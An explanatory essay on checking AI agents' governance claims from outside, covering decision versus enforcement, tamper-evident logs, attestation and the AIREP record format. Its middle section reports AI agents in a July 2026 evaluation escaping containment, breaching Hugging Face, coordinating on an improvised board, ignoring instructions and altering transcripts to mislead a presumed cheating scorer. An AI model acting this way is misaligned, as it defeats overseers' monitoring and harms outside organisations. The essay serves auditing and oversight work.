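# Checking AI governance and runtime security claims without trusting the system or its operator

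## The questions an outside checker must be able to answer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, such as sending an email, editing a file or moving money. Organisations that run agents place controls on them, such as spending limits, approval steps and closed networks, and make claims about those controls to customers, auditors, insurers and regulators. These claims are hard to check because the people who receive them did not see the system run, and most of the records they could consult come from the organisation that runs the system (the operator) or from the system itself.

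Few people dispute that agents' actions should be recorded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability as one of its principles for agents, meaning that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent did. Its practical guidance leaves deployers to protect the logs, even though the logs would often expose the deployers' own conduct.

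Suppose a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds of up to $100. The agent's requests reach the payment processor through a gateway, a program that passes or stops each one. The agent requests $80 for a customer, and the processor pays it. An hour later the agent requests $450 for someone else, and no money moves. The shop's insurer asks what happened. The operator replies that the gateway refused the $450 request under policy version 7, that the agent had no other network route, and that the approved model was running.

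That is a better answer than most, because it is specific enough to be wrong. An insurer who wanted to test it would have five questions:

1. Which component decided, and which enforced?
2. What policy was in force?
3. What was the network state?
4. Which component measured the running software, and what did it measure?
5. Are the records unaltered and complete, and can someone check them without the operator?

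The operator's phrase "the gateway refused" covers two jobs. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a policy decision point, which computes an access decision from the applicable policies, from a policy enforcement point, which enforces that decision. In the shop, the decision point compares 450 with 100 and returns "refuse", and the enforcement point, which holds the connection to the payment processor, drops the request. One program may do both jobs. If two programs split them, the decision point can return "refuse" while a misconfigured enforcement point forwards the request anyway. The shop then has a genuine record of a refusal even though the customer received $450. Checking each request before it runs need not slow an agent much. *Auditable Agents* (2026) puts the added delay at single-digit milliseconds.

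"Policy version 7" is a label, and anyone with access to the policy store can change the text it refers to. The insurer needs the text itself, the time it took effect, and some evidence that the decision point had loaded it. If version 7 actually set the limit at $500, the shop was lucky that something else, perhaps a timeout, caused the refusal.

A refusal at the gateway also protects the shop only if the agent has no other way to reach the money. Network state means both the destinations the agent could reach at that moment and the traffic that actually flowed. A firewall rule in a file is evidence of neither until someone shows that the rule was active. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents 84 times inside isolated networks whose only exit was a proxy that logged the traffic, and no outside connection succeeded on any run. They had built the isolation themselves, but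 an insurer given the same evidence by a shop would have to trust whoever ran the network.

The claim about the model depends on measurement, which in computer security means taking a hash of software, a configuration or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from any amount of data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. The name of the approved model in a settings file is not a measurement. A hash supplied by the agent is worth little, because a compromised agent can send the approved model's hash while running another model.

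### Why the shop's own papers do not settle it

The operator will probably offer its AI policy first. An article from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, says such documents "express intent, not proof". It also says a stored prompt and answer are not an audit trail, because they don't show whether a policy check ran or was bypassed. Technical settings are closer to the facts, but they still don't show what the system did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's configuration includes an approval step, but it can't settle a claim about what the agent sent in March because it doesn't record emails.

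A yearly certificate has a different weakness. An auditor who visits in March can examine the controls, test a sample of refunds and certify that the process works. By October, the shop may have moved from policy version 5 to version 7 and changed the model twice. The certificate is still decent evidence that the shop takes care over its controls, but it contains nothing about the $450 request.

The checker is left with the log. Figuera (2026) writes in *Notarized Agents* that all commercial agent-monitoring products rely on traces from the agent, its runtime or a proxy on the operator's side, so the monitored party produces the evidence about itself. Figuera is promoting a rival design, but Dai and colleagues found much the same when they audited sixteen agent frameworks. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only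 log, but the same software writes it, and the other thirteen lack even that. A language model read the source code, and a model from a second vendor agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. The human re-check did not sample any of these verdicts.

Zhao gives a short proof that reading the log more carefully will not help. Suppose the agent made a third request that afternoon, for another $450, got the money by bypassing the gateway, and recorded nothing. The log would hold the same two entries as if the agent had never made that request, so a checker who reads only the log must return the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the extra payment happened, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

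The operator's claim is also easier to refute than to support. One over-limit refund in the processor's books is enough to contradict it, provided the insurer can tie the refund to the agent and not to an employee who used the same account. Supporting the claim takes records from outside the agent that would have shown any such refund. Zhao therefore wants four things fixed before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and the period, the records with a named writer for each, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the shop, these might be policy version 7 with its full text, every refund the agent requested in October, the gateway's log and the processor's books, and a rule that one agent refund above $100 refutes the claim. Zhao invented the email case for teaching and has not tested the method.

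### What a sealed log protects

Vendors often reply that their logs are tamper-proof. This claim relies on digital signatures and hash chains as well as the hash itself. The holder of a private key computes a digital signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly that message. A hash chain links records in order. If *r*₁ is the $80 entry, *r*₂ is the $450 entry and *H* is the hash function, the log stores *h*₁ = *H*(*r*₁) beside the first entry and *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *r*₂) beside the second. Changing $80 to $90 later changes *h*₁, and therefore *h*₂ and every value that follows.

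A chained log does not expose changes made by someone who controls the log and can recompute its hashes. The log in *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for biosecurity screening of AI agents, has this limit. An administrator can rewrite it from any point or cut entries off the end. A shortened log passes the check because every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect either change, a second party, called a witness, must already hold the latest hash and the number of entries.

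This problem is decades older than AI agents. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method that takes little computation and protects the log entries a machine made before an intruder took it over. Each entry gets its own authentication key. The machine derives the next key by hashing the current one, then destroys the current one. An intruder who takes over the machine gets the current key but cannot work out earlier keys from it, and so cannot forge earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no security measure can protect entries made after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes.

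An agent's software may be faulty or dishonest from its first entry, which leaves no earlier, trustworthy entries to protect. Dai and colleagues tested this case with aider, a coding agent. They gave the harness (the software that drives the model and writes the record) a hash chain over its own record, then made it write false entries as it ran. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 where the harness left out the model's reply and 14 where it added a sentence the model never produced.

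### Attesters, verifiers and relying parties

Attestation lets engineers find out what software a remote machine is running without relying on that software. It is a statement of measurements signed with a key that hardware protects. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334, provides the common vocabulary and defines three main roles. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises that evidence, typically by comparing it with reference values such as known-good hashes, and issues a result. A relying party acts on the result. In the shop, the server that runs the model could be the attester, a testing firm that holds the approved model's hash could be the verifier, and the payment processor could be the relying party, accepting refund requests only from a server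 with a good result.

RFC 9334 allows one organisation to fill several roles. But if the shop also runs the verifier and supplies the reference values, the insurer must again take the shop's word.

Inside the attester, Birkholz and colleagues separate the part that measures from the part being measured, and they require that the measured part be unable to give the measuring part false information. The agent's own process therefore must not compute the model's hash. The separation is usually layered, and each layer measures the next before starting it. The bottom layer is a root of trust, a component about which no evidence exists, so somebody, normally the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. Shuqin Amberg asks in Futurium's *Frontier Questions 001*, a 2026 post on a European Commission discussion site, who verifies the governance software that produces everyone else's evidence. Attestation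 can only move that question down a layer or two, but it can at least identify the party whose honesty the whole check assumes.

### Five properties of a record

"Verified" can refer to at least five properties of a record, and any one of them can fail while the other four hold. Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since its writer finished it. Authorship means that the named writer produced it. Freshness means that it describes the moment in question and not an earlier one. Completeness means that no relevant event is missing from the set of records. Truth means that the record matches what happened.

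| Missing property | A refund record that has the other four |
|---|---|
| Integrity | The gateway logs the refused request as $540 by mistake. Its signature covers the request number, time and decision but not the amount, and a clerk later corrects the amount to $450. The record is now true and the signature still verifies, but the gateway did not write that figure. |
| Authorship | The agent and the gateway share a signing key. The agent writes an accurate and prompt entry for the refusal in the gateway's name, and nobody touches it afterwards. |
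| Freshness | On Monday the gateway refuses a $450 request and signs a correct, undated record. The operator hands over the same record when the insurer asks about Thursday. |
| Completeness | The gateway signs true and current records of the $80 payment and the $450 refusal. The agent then obtains $450 by another route, and no component writes an entry. |
| Truth | The gateway signs one entry per request, on time, and nobody alters them. The $450 entry reads "refused", but a fault in the enforcement point let the payment through. |

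Cryptography can prove integrity and authorship if the signature covers every field and each writer protects its own key. For freshness, Birkholz and colleagues describe three methods: a signed timestamp from a trustworthy clock; a nonce, an unpredictable number that the checker sends and the attester signs with its evidence; or an identifier that a third party distributes to both sides at intervals. A nonce shows that the attester signed after the checker sent the number, but the signed values may be older. A nonce also doesn't help with last Thursday's refusal, for which the insurer would want a timestamp from someone other than the shop.

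Completeness and truth are harder to check, because no operation on a record can reveal an event that nobody recorded. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for forensic records of agents, components outside the agent number every message on each channel they watch, so a missing message 42 between 41 and 43 shows up as a gap. This does not reveal messages on channels that nobody watches. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) instead scores an action by the share of its expected stages that have a receipt. If a refund should leave receipts for the request, the decision and the enforcement, and only two exist, the score is two thirds. The checker can use this score only for requests it already knows about.

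Figuera proposes that the receiving service sign the receipts. The payment processor would sign a receipt for the $80 refund with its own key, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge it, but if the owner is the shop, the insurer still needs the shop's help to read it. A processor also signs nothing for a request that never arrives. The lack of a receipt for the $450 is equally consistent with a refusal, a request the agent never made, and a payment through another processor. A refusal therefore needs its own evidence, recorded where it happened, so in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* blocked actions end with a "non-execution proof" instead of leaving no record.

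Dai and colleagues measured how much a second writer helps by keeping a ledger outside the harness and comparing it with the harness's own record. The ledger covered the traffic with the model, the processes started and the files changed. An item only in the ledger points to an omission, and an item only in the record points to a fabrication or a rewrite. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the check for fabrications and rewrites raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had dropped tool calls from its records on 19 of 28 runs, a fault nobody had planted, although everything that remained in those records was true. Careful reading is a poor substitute, since on an earlier set of records the best model reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and a human panel flagged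 37%.

The same researchers built a case that a ledger of model traffic cannot catch. They changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached either the model or the traffic record, so the record contained the false result too. The other half of the ledger had separately logged the test process's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change. For the shop, the equivalent is to compare the gateway's record of the request with the processor's record of the money.

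These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, run in a sandbox whose operator Dai and colleagues assumed was honest. To test that assumption, they retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. They accept that without such an outside copy, the ledger is only a consistency check under the operator's control.

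## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an investigation from the operators' own records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Both companies have published long accounts, and outside investigators have published another. An outsider can check some of this material without OpenAI's help, but almost everything about the agents comes from OpenAI's records.

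### Who held the records, and who published what

Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers. OpenAI held the agents' transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and the contents of a message board that the agents had improvised inside one of its internal services. Other traces were outside both companies' systems. The agents had worked from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) operated by a customer of the cloud firm Modal, and had stored files with a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also left material in public repositories. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security vendor HiddenLayer, examines over 500 of these items.

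Hugging Face published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported more than 17,000 recorded events and said the company did not know which model was behind them. By its own account, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI began an internal investigation after an alert about its own systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face again, and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

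The two companies found the matching credentials separately, which is good evidence that they were investigating the same event. The account of the match comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face could have contradicted it and instead published a timeline on 27 July that names OpenAI's agents.

The later accounts are less independent of one another. Hugging Face's timeline cites OpenAI's announcement for how the agents left the test environment. OpenAI released its technical report on 26 August, the same day that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI drew on their findings for its report, but they did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside their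 remit. Both reports interpret OpenAI's data on the message board, so where they agree about it, a reader still does not have two independent records.

### How many agents, and how many days

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board and together sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. Hugging Face counts roughly 17,600 actions by the attacker. Neither count can be used to check the other, since an action may involve no message and many messages led to no action. Hugging Face's timeline also refers to "the agent" in the singular, so the figure of 700 depends on OpenAI's records alone.

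The two sets of records do agree on when the activity peaked. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals from Hugging Face's reconstruction, with 7,677 actions on 11 July, about twice as many as on any other day. The message rate on OpenAI's side peaked the same day.

Some accounts give the incident three days and others five, because they measure different things.

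| Dates in 2026 | What happened in that period |
|---|---|
| 26 June to 13 July | The period that OpenAI set for the outside investigation |
| 9 to 13 July | The actions that Hugging Face recovered: five calendar days, or about four and a half days from first to last |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents' time inside Hugging Face's production systems: three calendar days, or about two and a half days in all |

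The total of 17,600 actions covers the whole five-day period. By noze's figures, 4,914 of them took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Quoting the total as actions inside Hugging Face overstates the number by more than a quarter.

The two companies' timelines seem to disagree on at least one point. A summary of Hugging Face's timeline by the blogger Dubach puts the first recovered administrator-level command on the outside sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events puts the first confirmed administrator-level access at 11:34, apparently on the same sandbox. OpenAI may have missed the earlier command, or the companies may have counted different things. Without Hugging Face's record, nobody outside OpenAI would have had a reason to question OpenAI's time.

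Hugging Face briefly acknowledges gaps in its evidence in the timeline summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The company counts the actions "that we were able to recover" and says it retrieved "some of the agent logs" from the outside sandbox while stopping the intrusion. It deciphered most, but not all, of the agents' encrypted material. The summary doesn't list the missing logs or estimate how many actions they recorded, so the count of 17,600 actions is best read as a minimum.

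The agents could also have deleted or rewritten entries in the sandbox logs before Hugging Face collected them, because they could run commands in the sandbox as administrators. Schneier and Kelsey's warning about entries made after a takeover applies here too. Hugging Face matched the recovered actions against its own platform logs. That comparison can expose false or missing entries for actions that reached Hugging Face, but not for actions elsewhere.

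### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but they used an estimated $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI gave them for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some detail about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say that, apart from what they flag in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

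The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI asked for the one on whether the test's design contributed. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, whether the company's planned fixes were adequate and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigation's dates also excluded agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training since May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

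The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff decided how to extract it. The first batch held about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is useful for following the attack but can't be used to find what the search terms missed. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first batch, using a plain text search for the message board's address. This was an improvement because an outsider can understand the rule and consider what it would leave out. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all, along with some 1.2 million entries from the message board. They checked the remaining 18.8 million entries in the same store with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like deliberate messages.

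They also tested for missing records by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. The method resembles the comparison of two ledgers that Dai and colleagues used, except that OpenAI had supplied both records. The test could detect an agent that appeared on the board but not in the transcripts, but it would miss one that was absent from both. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they had no third record to compare.

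The agents had tampered with some of this evidence. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they developed ways to make a transcript display one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain clear examples. Every successful case that the investigators found was a small, obvious trial, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also couldn't rule out that agents had edited or deleted messages on the board, but thought this was unlikely to have materially changed the data.

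OpenAI reports, more reassuringly, that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts that the investigators received. OpenAI does not explain which record it means, and an outsider would need to know that to judge the claim.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run the same model. The investigators spot-checked its work and found errors that they had missed for some time. They say they were not protected against deception by the model. In RFC 9334's terms, another copy of the system under test was doing part of the verifier's job. A different model would have been a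 better choice, although it would still have made ordinary errors.

An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. The investigators could not query it, so they could not rerun a task to see whether the behaviour recurred. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either.

### The five questions

**Decision and enforcement.** OpenAI reports that on 9 July its outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out another way. An insurer shown only the blocked attempt would have drawn the wrong conclusion, as with the shop's gateway. All the evidence for this episode comes from OpenAI. Hugging Face's enforcement is easier to believe because evidence of it comes from both companies. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and in OpenAI's transcripts the remaining agents write that their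 keys have stopped working.

OpenAI's report describes the rules for these tests only in general terms. Network restrictions varied by workload, and the tests ran without the filters OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity in its public products. The report does not include the text of the rules for the runs in question or evidence of which rules the network had loaded. The outside investigators learned that the agents had been told to use one intended flaw per task, but this was an instruction to a model, and many of the agents ignored it.

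**Network state.** Outside records helped most in checking network state. Hugging Face's logs, the recovered sandbox logs and the files in public repositories all show traffic from a system that OpenAI had meant to isolate, and one such connection is enough to refute a claim of isolation. These records can't show everywhere the agents went. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later updated its account to report limited use of four accounts on outside services. To confirm that there were no others, a checker would need OpenAI's complete traffic records, or every service the agents might have reached would have to search its own records.

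Hugging Face could not identify which model was running from its own evidence. The names and the 95-to-5 split come from OpenAI's data, and Wijk and colleagues don't rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI's report gives no hash of either model's weights. The company says it has moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, so someone could still hash them, but the result could show which weights were running in July only if OpenAI had recorded a hash at the time to compare it with.

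**Integrity and completeness.** Hugging Face and the forensic specialists it hired could examine Hugging Face's platform logs without OpenAI's involvement. Nobody outside OpenAI has had the same independent access to OpenAI's records. OpenAI says in its report that it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but elsewhere in the report it describes CrowdStrike as an expert retained to assist its lawyers. The report doesn't mention any outside party copying or countersigning the logs while the agents were running. OpenAI told the investigators that it collected the message board data on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

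Some of OpenAI's claims about the future are even harder to check. It says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, and someone with the transcripts and the monitor could test it, but the outside investigation did not cover it.

### When nobody reads the records

OpenAI had records of its agents' suspicious activity before it understood what they meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the internal service. It rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, when the leaders responsible for incident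 response still did not understand the significance of the message board. Hugging Face had less information about the agents, but it acted on what it had and disclosed the intrusion publicly before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

The Australian government had no such head start in the case of the Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system. The access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August does not mention it, and it is unclear whether the company knew by then. The portal's access logs, like Hugging Face's, would be evidence outside OpenAI's control. If the logs from June still exist, the government can compare them with OpenAI's account. Otherwise it has to accept OpenAI's word for when the access happened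 and how far it went.

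## AIREP: a signed record for each decision

A log entry could accurately record the connection that OpenAI blocked on 9 July and still not show that the agent then got out another way. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format that records such facts separately. The format, called the AI Runtime Evidence Protocol and now at version 0.2, divides the history of one governed action among four kinds of record.

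A Decision record reports what the policy component decided. A Control record reports that an instruction left one component or reached another. An Execution record comes from the component that carries out the action, and an Effect record is somebody's observation of the result. None of these can replace another. For example, a record of a decision to pay $80 doesn't show that the payment software received the instruction, and a record that it received the instruction doesn't show that it paid.

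Every record has its own identifier, a numbered place in a chain, and a scope statement listing what the record covers and leaves out. The signature protects the scope statement from later edits, but the statement is only as reliable as the producer that wrote it.

A Decision record adds a digest (hash) of the request, at least one basis for the decision (such as the name of a policy), and one of six directives: release, block, defer, redact, escalate to a human, or kill. A Control record points to the Decision, gives the instruction an identifier, and holds a digest of the authorised action. It also identifies which side is reporting. A gateway's report that it sent an instruction is not evidence that anything received it, so the receiving software must write its own Control record.

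The Execution record points to the same Decision and instruction. It holds a digest of the action the software reports carrying out, and gives the outcome as executed, failed or suppressed. For the shop's $450 refusal, the Decision's "block" directive shows only what the gateway decided, while an Execution record marked "suppressed" is the payment software's own report that it made no payment.

An Effect record points to one Execution and identifies the observer as the executor itself, an independent party or unknown. A verifier accepts a producer's claim that the observer is independent only after it has authenticated both the executor and the observer and its own policy treats them as separate.

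AIREP has no record kind for network state, and Abak leaves hardware attestation outside the core format. A producer can attach evidence about either in an extension.

### Hashing and signing

For an Execution record, the two constructions are:

```
hash      = SHA-256( "AIREP/0.2/hash/execution" + newline + canonical(record) )
signature = Ed25519( private key,
                     "AIREP/0.2/sig/execution" + newline + "ed25519" + newline + hash )
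```

Here "record" means everything in the record except its own hash and signature. It includes the previous record's hash, which links the records in a chain. SHA-256 is a standard hash function and Ed25519 is a standard signature algorithm. The hash goes into the second line as text, prefixed with "sha256:".

"Canonical" refers to a published standard, RFC 8785, for writing data in exactly one way. Without it, two programs could store the same record with its fields in a different order and get different hashes. Repeated fields are a worse problem. If a file contains the same field twice, first with 80 and then with 800, some programs keep the first value and others the last. An AIREP verifier must reject such a file before interpreting it any further.

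The opening text names the version and the kind of record, so nobody can pass off a signature on a Decision as one on an Execution. The verifier takes the public key and the algorithm from its own list of accepted producers and ignores any key in the record, because a forger could sign a record with a new key and include that key in it.

### The $80 refund in four kinds of record

Suppose the shop's gateway now passes approved refunds to a separate payment program, which calls the payment processor. The agent requests $80 for a customer. The middle column below shows the records if all goes well, and the last column shows them if the payment program sends $800. *H* is again the hash function.

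| Record and writer | $80 authorised, $80 paid | $80 authorised, $800 paid |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, by the gateway | Release; basis: refund policy version 7 | The same |
| Control, by the gateway | Dispatched; authorised action *H*(refund $80) | The same |
| Control, by the payment program | Received; authorised action *H*(refund $80) | The same |
| Execution, by the payment program | Executed; executed action *H*(refund $80) | Executed; executed action *H*(refund $800) |
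| Effect, by the payment processor | $80 left the shop's account | $800 left the shop's account |

A program that Abak calls the reconciler checks how the records fit together. Its central test is whether the authorised digest equals the executed digest:

*D*(authorised) = *D*(executed)

If the approved and paid amounts are both $80, the test returns SATISFIED. If $800 was paid instead, it returns FAILURE, and one failed check makes the overall summary FAILURE. The gateway's decision log alone cannot show this error, because the gateway worked correctly and all its signatures are valid. The cause might be a misplaced decimal point, or an attacker who changed the amount between approval and payment.

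The good case may still not receive an overall SATISFIED. The reconciler marks coverage of the intended targets as NOT_EVALUATED unless someone supplies a list of every component the instruction was meant to reach. Under Abak's summary rule, a single unevaluated check makes the overall result INCOMPLETE.

Both programs must describe the action identically before hashing it. If one writes "80" and the other "80.00", the digests differ and the reconciler reports a failure on a correct payment. The insurer also needs that description from the shop, because it can't read the amount directly from the digest. But the digest doesn't hide the amount well. Refunds up to $100 come in only 10,000 whole-cent amounts, so anyone who knows the other details can hash each amount until one matches. Abak warns about this sort of guessing.

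If the Execution record is missing, the reconciler reports it as MISSING and cannot compare the digests. The summary is correctly INCOMPLETE, because the payment program may never have run, it may have run and lost its record, or the shop may have withheld the record. The processor's Effect record cannot replace the missing record, since it refers to an Execution that the reconciler cannot find.

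This lets a dishonest shop soften a bad result by withholding the Execution record for the $800 payment, which changes the result from FAILURE to INCOMPLETE. The insurer's contract could treat a missing Execution record for any approved refund as a breach. A later record in the chain that contains the missing record's hash would also reveal the gap, but no such record exists if the missing one was the last in its chain.

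The insurer should also read the processor's figure, because Abak does not compare the observed amount with the approved amount. It checks whether each execution has an Effect record, which execution the record refers to and who observed it.

### Instructions that must reach several places

A refund goes to one payment program, but an order to stop refunds may have to reach several gateways. Abak's companion draft, *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (2026), sets out how to account for such orders. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it.

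Each pair of one instruction and one target is counted separately. If the shop orders gateways A and B to stop, there are two pairs. If A acknowledges the order and applies it but B sends nothing back, only A's pair is confirmed, so nobody may report that the order reached both targets. B's silence doesn't show that the order failed to arrive, either. A record that a deadline passed without an acknowledgement is a valid observation, but only of what the shop could see by that time.

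Whoever does the count must fix the list of targets before looking at the replies. If the list came from the replies, it would omit B, and the shop could report complete delivery. The person who writes a fixed list could still forget a gateway C, which would then not appear in any total. Abak therefore requires a separate statement of whether anyone has verified that the list is complete or the operator merely declares it so.

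If A passed a refund to the processor before the stop order took effect, the later record of the stop doesn't mean that refund was blocked. The current AIREP reconciler does not fully implement this accounting.

### What the assurance classes establish

The verifier also assigns each record to one of three classes. A record reaches AIREP-Core if it has the right structure and its hash is correct. This is weak evidence, since anyone can write a false chain from scratch and compute correct hashes for it.

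AIREP-Authenticated adds a check of authorship. The signature must verify under a key that the verifier has already accepted for that producer and has not revoked. AIREP-Witnessed adds a signed statement from an independent witness, which gives the chain's identity, its latest hash and sequence number, its length and the time. If the shop then cuts off records that the witness had already counted, a verifier will notice. The verifier must have its own reasons for accepting the witness as a separate party, because one person could hold both the producer's key and the witness's. If the verifier lacks the information for one of these checks, it withholds the higher class.

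Once the verifier revokes a key, every record signed with it drops to Core, including honest records from before the key was stolen. A date written by the producer can't prove that a record predates the theft, because a thief could write the same date. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme protected entries made before a takeover by changing keys, but AIREP's classes offer no equivalent. If a shop reported a theft after a bad month and the insurer revoked the key, the evidence that the shop wrote that month's records could be weakened.

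Suppose the payment program sends $800 but writes an Execution record with the digest for $80. The record has the right structure and a correct hash, so it reaches Core. The program signs it with its own accepted key, so it reaches Authenticated. The witness signs the latest hash of the chain, so the record reaches Witnessed. The reconciler also finds matching digests. These checks cover only the record's bytes, the key and the chain, not the transfer itself, which only the payment processor observed.

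Abak acknowledges that AIREP does not establish whether a reported event happened. If a shop truthfully advertised "witnessed" refund records, a customer could easily think the refunds themselves had been witnessed.

The reconciler's verdict is also separate from the records' classes. A record needs only a valid structure and a correct hash to enter the reconciliation, so an unsigned Execution record can contribute to a SATISFIED comparison. The reconciler displays each record's class beside its findings, but an insurer who reads only the summary would miss the classes.

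### Which policy applied

The gateway's Decision record names refund policy version 7. AIREP requires a stated basis like this and lets the producer attach policy evidence by digest, but it doesn't require the exact text that was in force. If the shop later changes the policy's text but keeps the label "version 7", the old records still verify, and the insurer cannot learn from them which limit the gateway applied. Abak acknowledges this and says that testing whether a past decision followed the policy requires additional evidence.

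A checker usually runs such a test by replay, feeding the recorded request and policy into the same evaluation and comparing the result with the recorded decision. Replay works only if the evaluation always gives the same answer for the same inputs and the record preserves all those inputs.

In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) design a policy checker around these conditions. It denies a request if any matching rule denies it. Otherwise, it sends the request to a person if a matching rule requires review, required evidence is missing or no rule matches. It allows all other requests. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. Each response includes a hash of the complete set of policies, and the record ties the decision to a policy version and a time. If the shop later produces a text for version 7, the insurer can hash it and check whether it matches.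 The shop must keep the text, because nobody can recover it from the hash.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues distinguish this historical replay from re-execution, which runs an old case through the current software. Re-execution tests today's system, but an insurer with a question about an October refund needs October's rules. In their own benchmark of 60,000 synthetic cases, the full system wrongly allowed none, but it wrongly allowed 6.65% when they removed the part that handles policy changes over time. The benchmark's correct answers follow the same logic as the system, so the zero is weak evidence of how it would handle real requests.

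VeriWeave Govern makes replay harder because it scores each piece of evidence with a small statistical model and accepts the evidence if the score passes a threshold. A checker therefore needs the fitted model and the threshold from the time of the decision, as well as the policy.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a single evidence record for each decision. One component, the reasoning plane, decides. Four enforcement planes, for network, identity, endpoint and data, carry the decision out. For an action *a*, the record is

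*e*(*a*) = ⟨Π, *D*(*a*), *C*, *R*, χ, μ⟩

Π is the chain of people and programs that passed authority down to the agent, for example from the shop's owner to a customer-service agent to a refund agent. Each can pass on only the permissions it holds. *D*(*a*) is the decision, *C* is the set of policy clauses that produced it, and *R* is the status each enforcement plane reports. χ holds identifiers that link related records, and μ is the cryptographic seal.

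*R* is a useful addition because each plane signs its own report, and the network plane's report is at least a claim about network controls. But in these reports, as in AIREP's Execution records, components describe their own work, and the same operator may well run all four planes.

The decision procedure takes four inputs: the chain of authority, the action, the policy and the state of the session. Tallam argues that the same inputs always give the same decision, so a checker can reproduce the decision from the record. The record as defined doesn't quite support this. It has no place for session state, such as the day's running total that a checker would need if the shop's policy capped refunds at $200 per customer per day. The procedure also discards expired permissions, so a checker must replay it using the time of the original decision. And because *C* holds only the clauses that applied,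 a checker could confirm that they lead to the decision but would need the complete policy to discover whether the gateway had skipped another clause.

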